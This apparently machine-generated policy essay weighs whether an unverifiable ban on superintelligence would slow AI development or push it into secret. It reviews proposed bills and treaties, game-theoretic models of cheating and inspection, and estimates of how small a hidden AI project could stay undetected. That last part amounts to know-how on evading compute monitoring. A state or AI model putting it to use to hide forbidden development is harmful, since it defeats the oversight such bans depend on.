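# Whether a superintelligence ban that cannot be verified would help or backfire

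## The proposed bans and the opposing predictions

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it, and since 2025 scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed bans on building it. Some of these bans would take effect before anyone can reliably check whether a rival country is following the same rule. Critics predict that such a ban would lead developers to work in secret and give whoever cheats the lead. Supporters predict that the law, public disapproval, and the loss of money and skilled people would slow the work even where checking is poor.

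The argument involves both verification and enforcement, which people often confuse. Verification covers the processes that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping a rule, usually by detecting breaches. Enforcement is what others do to a violator once they know of a breach. Either can exist without the other. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. The announcement made the breach easy to verify, but Britain, France and Italy protested without imposing a penalty. By contrast, American courts send people to prison for insider trading, even though regulators often cannot tell whether a particular share purchase was based on a remark overheard at dinner.

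Detection probability is the chance that somebody discovers a breach in time for others to respond. A secret AI project discovered only after it has succeeded therefore counts as undetected. A ban is unverifiable if a serious breach has a substantial chance of going undetected. Verifiability is a matter of degree, since the same inspectors might be nearly certain to find a data centre the size of a village but quite likely to miss one the size of a warehouse.

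### What each proposal would forbid

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, counted 32,214 signatories soon after the launch. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

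The statement is not binding and has no provisions on verification or military work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its best-known signatories, called it “not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense”. He reads it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much more concrete. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Its definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, covered systems that “match or exceed” human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation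 to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The earlier wording might have covered products already on sale. The later wording is still broader than FLI's definition, which requires a system to outperform all humans at essentially everything.

The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems with “superintelligence precursor characteristics”, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written its safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*,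 puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 computing operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that it presumes carry systemic risk.

The ban applies to any "person or entity", which clearly covers companies, universities and individuals but less clearly the Pentagon. The sponsors' summary mentions neither military nor intelligence projects, and American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that rule to the Postal Service in 2019. Whether "entity" includes the federal government depends on how the bill defines the word. For the developers it does cover, the bill prescribes fairly thorough checks. Firms would submit plans before development and obtain approval before deployment, and the department would monitor frontier systems at every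 stage. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

The British counterpart is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition covering systems that could seriously damage national security through their capability to “neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities”. Because this definition does not compare the machine with human intelligence, it might include a fairly narrow system that was very good at disabling government networks and exclude a brilliant one that posed no threat to the authorities.

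The bill would create criminal offences, require monitoring of precursors, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that predates the version Sobel presented, gives its purpose as preventing development within the United Kingdom, and that statement of purpose does not distinguish between public and private developers. But British courts apply a presumption, much like the American one, that an Act does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. A Ministry of Defence project could therefore escape the ban unless the operative clauses explicitly bind the Crown.

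The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, proposes a treaty instead. Its November 2025 draft is an agreement between states, centred on the United States and China, in which each state would limit its own projects and those of its companies. Verification is central to the design, which would gather AI chips into facilities that foreign inspectors can monitor.

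### Where the bills stand

Neither American bill is close to becoming law. Both were in committee in November 2026, according to Landes, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described them as unlikely to pass that autumn's Republican Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in 2027. The new Congress would be more favorable, since Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, and President Trump has told the United Nations that he opposes any “globalist scheme to control” AI.

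Voters' concern about AI and data centres also does not necessarily mean that they want to outlaw superintelligence. More than half of respondents in an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But Landes notes that the roughly 33 restrictive data-centre measures that passed in local ballots mostly reflected worries about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure.

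The British government had declined to support Sobel's bill before he presented it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported No 10's reply that a ban was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the second reading, at which MPs debate a bill's principles, for 13 November. On 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP. The headline does not show what happened to Sobel's bill on the 13th. Bills from individual members rarely become law, since they get little parliamentary time and usually lack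 government support.

Burnham has since moved towards international rules, but not towards a ban. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that he wants the G20 countries to adopt in 2027 as a “Manchester Compact”: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None of the four forbids a class of system. The companies' own suggestions are similar. For example, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

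### A national ban and a treaty

A government that bans superintelligence can check on its own firms by licensing large data centres, demanding accounts, questioning employees under oath and sending in the police with a warrant. It has none of these powers in another country. The American bill might therefore give the government a high chance of catching a violation by a company in California but have no effect on a laboratory in Hangzhou.

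A Chinese laboratory that built a superintelligence after Congress banned it would not be defecting, because a defector breaks a ban that binds it, and an act of Congress does not bind Chinese firms. Under a national ban, the work can move openly to places the ban doesn't reach. A treaty extends the ban to the rival country and may create a right to inspect it, but a member could sign and then run a covert project. A national ban is also weak because the state is its own inspector. If the army wants the forbidden system, the officials who would have to find the project work for the same government.

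A contributor to *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, an online discussion of an earlier American proposal, illustrates the difference with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The contributor complains that reformers keep trying to ban it inside the United States, “so people can just do that in Norway and Wuhan instead”, with no global restriction to stop them. The contributor concludes that people who fear superintelligence should seek a global rule.

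Both bills try to close this gap by requiring governments to seek international agreements, and the American one adds export controls. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. According to Roll Call, he responds that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair reply to a company that would prefer to regulate itself, but it does not address the worry about China. Representative Ro Khanna comes closer to addressing it by calling for an agreement with Beijing on “basic inspections and safety standards”.

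### Why a ban might backfire

The backfire case contains at least four causal claims, and they need not stand or fall together.

The most familiar prediction is displacement, in which the banned activity moves to other places, owners or forms instead of ending. The gain-of-function argument is one version. A reader's comment under thezvi's post gives the version that worries people most about AI, in which the statement's conditions suppress publicly visible work until “secret military developments” show that somebody carried on. Both rest on analogy or guesswork, and neither includes an estimate of how much work would move. The amount matters because a ban that pushed a tenth of the effort underground and ended the rest would still slow the field enormously.

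A second claim is that a ban rewards defectors. If most developers stop, anyone who continues faces less competition, and the prize for building superintelligence first may grow. Trump has said that “whoever wins superintelligence wins”. Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner who signed the FLI statement, denies that there is a prize, arguing that neither the United States nor China “wins” by building something far smarter than itself that it cannot control. If Harris is right and every government believes him, a cheat gains nothing and a ban needs much less policing. But even if he is right, a government that does not believe him will still be tempted to cheat, and everyone will share the consequences. Harris also points out that China's president, Xi Jinping, and President Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That agreement included no inspections, so it shows that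 the two governments can make an unverified promise, but not whether they would keep one that required them to give up more.

A third argument is that banning something advertises its strategic value. People who argue this usually cite Shiro Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme and reportedly argued that germ weapons must be effective, or the powers would not have bothered to outlaw them. The argument applies poorly to superintelligence. A president has already told the world's assembled governments that the winner of this race wins everything, and companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it, so a ban would probably do little more to advertise its value.

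The remaining claim is that a ban could create false assurance, which is unjustified confidence that a danger has ended because a law forbids it. Governments that believe the problem is solved may stop looking for violators and neglect their defences. Critics have said this for decades about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The contributor who wrote about Norway and Wuhan calls the convention “wildly inadequate on its face”. The danger arises only when people trust a ban more than they should, so it would be smaller if the ban's own supporters kept telling everyone that it was unverifiable.

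Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst and the most prominent critic of the FLI statement, argues that without global coordination somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. He also argues that coordination strong enough to prevent this would mean a global body with essentially unchecked power, which he considers worse. This argument is sometimes grouped with predictions of secret programmes, but Ball does not predict them. He also objects to the condition that developers must first show superintelligence to be safe, because he cannot see how existing research could continue under it. He says he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply read “we shouldn't do this ever”. Sriram Krishnan, another critic, endorsed Ball's position.

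Ball's opponents attacked the dichotomy. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why even Ball's imagined version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Another respondent observed that governments already forbid unsafe technologies without concentrating power in one place. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, which came before anyone had settled what "child" or "labour" meant. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and on that point he is surely right. His objection to concentrating power also counts against the remedy for an unverifiable ban, because the more intrusive the checking MIRI wants, the more power someone must hold to do it.

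### Why a ban might slow the work anyway

Supporters rely on mechanisms that do not depend on catching every violator, the first of which is legal risk. ControlAI's bill includes criminal offences, and Sanders and Casar threaten individuals with prison and companies with what they call the "corporate death penalty". Executives of a listed company may be unwilling to risk such penalties even if the chance of being caught is modest, but an official acting on secret orders from a head of state has much less to fear.

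The same threat could also make it harder to raise money and hire staff. Frontier AI is expensive, and investors have a reason to put their money elsewhere if the state can dissolve the company. Some of the people a covert project would want to hire already favour a ban. The Los Angeles Times names two supporters of the American bill who work at leading laboratories, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, and Scholz considers an “existential catastrophe” the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support does not mean that such people would resign, or that a project could not find replacements.

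The FLI statement depends on stigma, meaning disapproval that discourages an activity even without a penalty. Thezvi and Alexander both defend the statement as a way to create common knowledge, so that people who privately oppose superintelligence learn that many others do too, and that those others also know how common the opposition is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remembers colleagues there saying that they had to sell the public on human-level AI or people would get angry and not let them build it. If he remembers correctly, at least some developers saw public disapproval as a real constraint. In FLI's own poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% favoured the current unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the second figure that 95% “don't want a race to superintelligence”, which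 overstates the result, since someone can want regulation and still want to win the race.

Finally, MIRI and others who favour a verified agreement hope that people inside a forbidden project will report it, and a large project has many potential informants. Stigma would help, because an employee who thinks the work is monstrous is more likely to talk. Informants seem most useful against a private company in a country with courts and a free press. An engineer in a secret state laboratory would have to get the news to a foreign government, and might go to prison for it.

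## Formal models of bans whose breach can go unseen

Whether a ban drives work underground depends partly on what a developer stands to gain by cheating, and a short inequality captures most of what matters. Let G be the prize, meaning whatever a party would gain by secretly building superintelligence first, and let s be the chance that its secret project succeeds. The detection probability is p, and S is the sanction that others impose if they find the project in time. C stands for costs that the cheat bears even if nobody ever finds out, such as the expense of secrecy, slower work, and the trouble of recruiting people for something their colleagues despise. The party cheats if

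s(1 − p)G > pS + C

The left side is the expected gain from a secret project, which must escape discovery, with probability 1 − p, and then work. On the right, the cheat incurs the sanction with probability p and incurs C regardless. In this inequality, timely discovery ends the project and complying has a value of zero. The inequality also assumes that the party cares only about averages, so a government that greatly fears coming second would cheat more readily than the formula implies.

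### When cheating pays

The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI project. In every row, G is 100, p is 0.1 and S is 50.

| Case | s | C | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision | Detection probability that would deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High hidden costs | 0.2 | 15 | 18 | 20 | Complies | 7% |
| Low hidden costs | 0.2 | 5 | 18 | 10 | Cheats | 21% |
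| High hidden costs, but rivals have stopped | 0.5 | 15 | 45 | 20 | Cheats | 35% |

Supporters of an unverifiable ban expect the hidden costs of cheating, C, to be high enough to deter it. When s is 0.2, a party whose hidden costs exceed 20 will comply even if the chance of detection is zero, so a ban without any verification can work in principle. Critics expect the ban to reward defectors by raising s, their chance of winning. When rivals stop, a project that had one chance in five of winning may have one in two, and costs that used to deter it no longer do. Punishment alone is an inefficient remedy, because a cheat who expects to escape nine times out of ten discounts the sanction by nine-tenths. To restore compliance at s = 0.5, the sanction would have to rise from 50 to 300.

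Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a ban raises or lowers s. Rivals' restraint raises it, but losing skilled staff, chips and published research lowers it. If those losses brought s back to 0.2, the party would comply again. Bigger projects are more likely to succeed but also easier to find, so inspectors who could spot only the biggest ones would still do a lot of good if small projects were unlikely to succeed.

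*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)*, which discusses building compliance checks into AI chips, compares possible agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning. By that measure, an agreement with good verification does well even if cheating is easy to start, because the other side can detect the cheating early and abandon the agreement, leaving the cheater only a short head start.

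Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a similar condition for a pause between two countries. In the worked example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that secretly breaks out and succeeds gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheater gets the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating is then no better than complying if the probability of detection is about 32%. This threshold is encouragingly low, but it depends on Gan's illustrative payoffs, in which a successful breakout is only modestly better than cooperation. If a successful breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the required detection probability would rise to 83%. A president who believes that the winner of the race wins everything would presumably assign it a value closer to 10.

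Even in Gan's example, monitoring at the 32% threshold would deter cheating, but 68% of breakouts would still succeed if anyone attempted them. Monitoring is also expensive, and the most either country would pay for would catch only about half of breakouts within the 12 months available. The agreement depends on both governments calculating whether cheating is worthwhile and getting the same answer.

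### A slower field with a different leader

Suppose a ban replaces 100 units of open effort with 10 units of secret effort. If progress is proportional to effort, the field moves at a tenth of its old speed. But returns to research probably diminish. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace. The secret projects would then move at about 32% of the old speed, and work that would have taken three years in the open would take them nine and a half.

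Either way, progress slows a great deal, but every remaining project is secret. Supporters who predicted a slowdown and critics who predicted that cheats would lead the field would both be right. The leaders might also be unusually reckless, since developers who worry about losing control of a superintelligence have an extra reason to obey the ban.

The same distinction matters when one country bans the work and another does not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, gives this danger as a reason for a global halt. Gan estimates how long a leader that stops would stay ahead. In the baseline scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries. When the leader halts, the follower has fewer discoveries left to absorb as the gap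 closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Gan derived the 81% from scenario figures proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it will also slow a secret laboratory that relies on other people's published work when they stop publishing.

In Gan's scenario, a one-year halt by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If both countries halt for the year, it falls only slightly further, to 27%. But a leader that halts alone has to restart after that year or the follower overtakes it, so the result supports a temporary national pause and not a permanent national ban. The result also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. For a two-year mutual pause, the probability of catastrophe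 is 7% on that assumption and 79% if the slower country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too. Because the estimate changes so much with this assumption, the model is not enough to establish whether delay reduces the danger.

Some partial restraints are worse than none in Gan's scenario. A rule that caps the leader's monthly risk makes the leader's own programme safer but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets a careless follower catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on rivals who can deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, gives another reason to worry about closing the gap. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

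### Fear among parties that would rather comply

In the models so far, a party that cheats does so for what it could gain. Governments that would all prefer to keep a ban can also break it because they fear that others will cheat. Two standard games show the difference between these motives.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both complied. Trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain its rival would comply would still do better by cheating. People who think an AI race is inevitable usually have something like this in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disputes this view, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

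In an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma, each side wants to comply if the other complies and to cheat only if the other cheats. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents this kind of problem, because a race risks war, loss of control, and the end of democracy in the country that wins. They illustrate it with a score of 10 for each side if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 2, and the side it betrays gets nothing. (Their printed table puts the last two scores in the reverse of the usual order, but the argument works only this way round.)

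With those scores, a government should comply if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation. That conclusion depends heavily on the score of 10 for mutual restraint. If the score were 3, still higher than for any other outcome, each government would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would comply.

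Fear can easily push confidence below the threshold. Suppose two governments both want restraint, but each needs to be 60% confident that the other will comply. The first is 70% sure that the second wants restraint, but sees a one-in-five chance that even a second government that wanted restraint would cheat because it suspected the first. The chance of compliance is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so the first government cheats. The second may well be making the same calculation. Inspections would correct the mistake if the ban were verifiable, but without them each government could spend years preparing against a project that did not exist.

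Something like this happened with the atomic bomb, though no ban was in force. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's 1947 remark in Newsweek that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

If the real situation is an assurance game, fairly weak measures such as public statements, domestic laws and open research might be valuable, because they could raise a rival's confidence even if none would catch a determined cheat. Katzke and Futerman themselves doubt that promises mean much when a state's survival is at stake, and they trust verification more. In a prisoner's dilemma, such measures would achieve nothing unless they also increased the downsides of cheating or reduced its chance of success.

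Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out which game governments are playing. They model two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing makes a state faster but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The answer depends on how bad losing control would be compared with the value of winning safely. Their formulas give these results for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about who would win:

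- If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game, called Trust, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races, and they call the result Safe Harmony.

The model's fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. The leader has a good chance of winning without cutting corners, so it pauses, while the laggard sees racing as its only chance to win. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's capability scale, this happens when losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. In that range, the laggard would race despite any ban that relied on goodwill.

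The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which wants the moratorium. A more serious problem is that a "pausing" state in the model can still win. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. The model therefore compares a careful race with a careless one, and a lasting ban would require both states to give up considerably more.

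*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each decide only whether to hurry to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Its basic game explicitly assumes that exactly one of them will build it. The report finds that countries hurry when the perceived advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. When the risk is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. The game is useful for thinking about limits on the speed of development, but it cannot represent a successful ban because one country always builds the system.

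### Inspection that reveals too little or too much

Two rivals could save a great deal of money by settling their disputes on the terms that an arms race would produce, without buying the arms, and either could prove its good faith by opening its territory to inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help win a war.

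In their model, one state may arm and the other watches it. In each period, the first state can fund a weapons effort that has a small chance of succeeding. It also chooses whether to open up or stay closed, which leaves the watcher dependent on spies and satellites. Openness makes cheating easier to detect but may improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict. The watcher can reward compliance with a better settlement of their disputes. If it detects cheating, it can withdraw the reward, arm in response or attack.

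A deal without inspections works only if the watcher's own intelligence-gathering is good enough to deter cheating. If inspections had no military side effects, the two states could always reach a deal with imperfect inspections, however tempting cheating was. When openness exposes other secrets, a deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the bargain. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more openness than that limit allows.

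Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes but still obstructed inspectors, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. The inspections revealed enough to make Baghdad feel unsafe but not enough to reassure Washington. By contrast, the great powers limited large warships between the world wars, which spies could count without permission.

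The model implies that an unverifiable ban on superintelligence would not hold, because there would be no inspections and intelligence on the other side would fall short of the minimum. Supporters can reply that Coe and Vaynman leave out stigma and defecting engineers, and assume that the cost of arming in any one period is fairly small. A high enough cost would lower the minimum. But the model also leaves out false alarms, which seem likely with AI because a data centre doing permitted work may look a lot like one doing forbidden work. In an assurance game, a false alarm could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

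Katzke and Futerman apply Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and reach a hopeful conclusion. They accept that nobody could verify a treaty on AI in general, because its civilian and military uses look alike and both are spreading everywhere. But they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which governments could keep separate from military computers so that inspectors would learn few other secrets. They concede that the argument weakens if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. It would also weaken if the army ran the project, since inspectors would then have to visit the places governments most want to hide.

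A bargain can also make compliance more attractive. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, which a ban alone would not offer. The pact is self-enforcing, but when the rewards of pre-eminence are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

The longer a pause lasts, the harder it can be to keep p high, because p counts only discoveries that come early enough. In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. A follower that breaks out on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, but one that waits two years needs only 5.7. Monitoring must therefore keep improving, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring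 keeps the agreement viable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost.

Those dates depend on Gan's invented payoffs, but the trend seems right for any ban that lets the number of chips grow. A ban that froze the number of chips would stop the trend, at least until better algorithms made each chip more useful.

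### What rivals know about each other

Inspectors who visit a laboratory may learn how capable it is as well as whether it is obeying the rules. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argue in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge of capability can be dangerous. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of skill and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The team with the highest skill minus safety always wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

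In one case of the model, two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and skill can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' skill. Teams that discover they are closely matched skimp on precautions to get ahead. More competitors usually raise the risk, and with five such teams it is 60% even when no team knows anyone's skill.

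Emery-Xu and colleagues revise the finding about information by adding luck. In their model of a race between two states, the more capable state is likelier to win but not certain to. They call a race more decisive when a small lead counts for more; Armstrong and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which the best team always wins. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Knowing a rival's capability can lead states to take more care when they are far apart in capability, but to cut precautions when they are close. The first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so publishing both states' capabilities usually makes the race safer than leaving each to know only its own.

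Both models give one reason to hope a ban would help, since a ban that drove out most developers would leave fewer competitors. But in both models, every developer is racing and knows that the others are too. Under an unverifiable ban, a state may not know whether it has any rivals. A state that cheated alone could take more care because it had no one to beat, or it might hurry because it feared inspectors. Neither model includes inspectors.

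### A prize the winner might not keep

G, the benefit in the cheating condition, could be negative, because winning could be worse than never having tried if the superintelligence escaped its builder's control. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 100 to its builder and losing control is worth −1,000. If the chance of losing control is 1%, G is 99 − 10, or 89. At 10%, G is 90 − 100, or −10, and a government that accepted the 10% figure would have no reason to cheat even if detection were impossible.

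Tristan Harris's claim that nobody wins this race amounts to saying that G is negative. If he is right, it hardly matters who leads, and a ban that slows the work helps even if the only projects left are ones that violate it. Who leads would matter a great deal, however, if a builder could keep control.

A government that believes the 1% figure will still be tempted, however. Roussel and colleagues accept that perceptions drive the decision, and they argue that fear of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up. Their evidence shows that governments became worried enough to study the problem, but not that they think the prize is worthless. Persuading most governments would not be enough either, because the most optimistic one with the means to build superintelligence is the most likely to cheat.

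A government might also build despite the risk. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it builds. If a ban convinced it that the chance of China building one was only 5%, it would stop. A ban could therefore succeed by making each government think the other less likely to build, even if neither changed its view of the danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

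The danger of a race can also undermine deterrence. In Gan's model, the punishment for cheating is that the other country resumes the race. When Gan gives a race the scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe, instead of the mild risks of the main example, the leader would rather tolerate the follower's cheating than resume it. No amount of monitoring deters a follower who knows this. Six months of safety research during the pause reduce the danger enough to make the threat of a renewed race credible, but by month 10.4 growth in computing power has made monitoring too expensive, so the agreement is viable for about four months.

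## Estimates of how well a secret AI project could be hidden

Researchers have estimated how big a secret AI project could get before outsiders noticed it, but nobody has measured the probability of detecting one. The estimates depend mostly on how many chips the project uses. Researchers usually count in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

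### What a large project gives away

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs bulky cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection from space at about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100s. The figure comes from a single test of an automated classifier, which recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can presumably detect smaller ones.

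Whether 10,000 chips is a lot depends on what the ban forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which limit the total computation in a training run. The strictest of these limits is 10^24 operations, in MIRI's draft treaty, and the loosest is 10^27. The times in this table assume that each H100 runs at 40% of its maximum speed of about 10^15 operations a second.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 | Would outsiders notice an undisguised facility? |
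|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 790 years | Very unlikely |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 79 years | Unlikely |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Probably |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 10 months | Almost certainly |

A developer with a thousand chips could exceed MIRI's limit in a month, so looking for large buildings would not be enough to verify that limit. Exceeding the loosest limit within a year would take nearly 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of that size would be difficult to hide, though they don't rule out that it could be done.

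A strict ban is harder to check than a loose one, but missing a small breach of it may matter less. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times as much computation as MIRI would allow, and it was not a superintelligence. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous.

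Ownership records also help to detect secret projects. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more work. Many of those probably belong to small firms that nobody has catalogued, but a suspicious government could not be sure of that.

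New chips are much easier to track than those already sold. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today.

Spending would reveal only the biggest projects. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, which a large state could easily hide in its defence budget. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* calculates that a programme taking the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak would cost about $122 billion a year, and one taking Apollo's share about $244 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system in 2030 will also need 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output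 of nine large nuclear reactors.

A cheater would need to hide a facility that large only if it had to keep up with an open race. If a ban had stopped the race, the cheater could take the lead with a far smaller one.

### Ideas, small experiments and permitted data centres

Work on better algorithms leaves much less evidence than data centres do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 GPUs. Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

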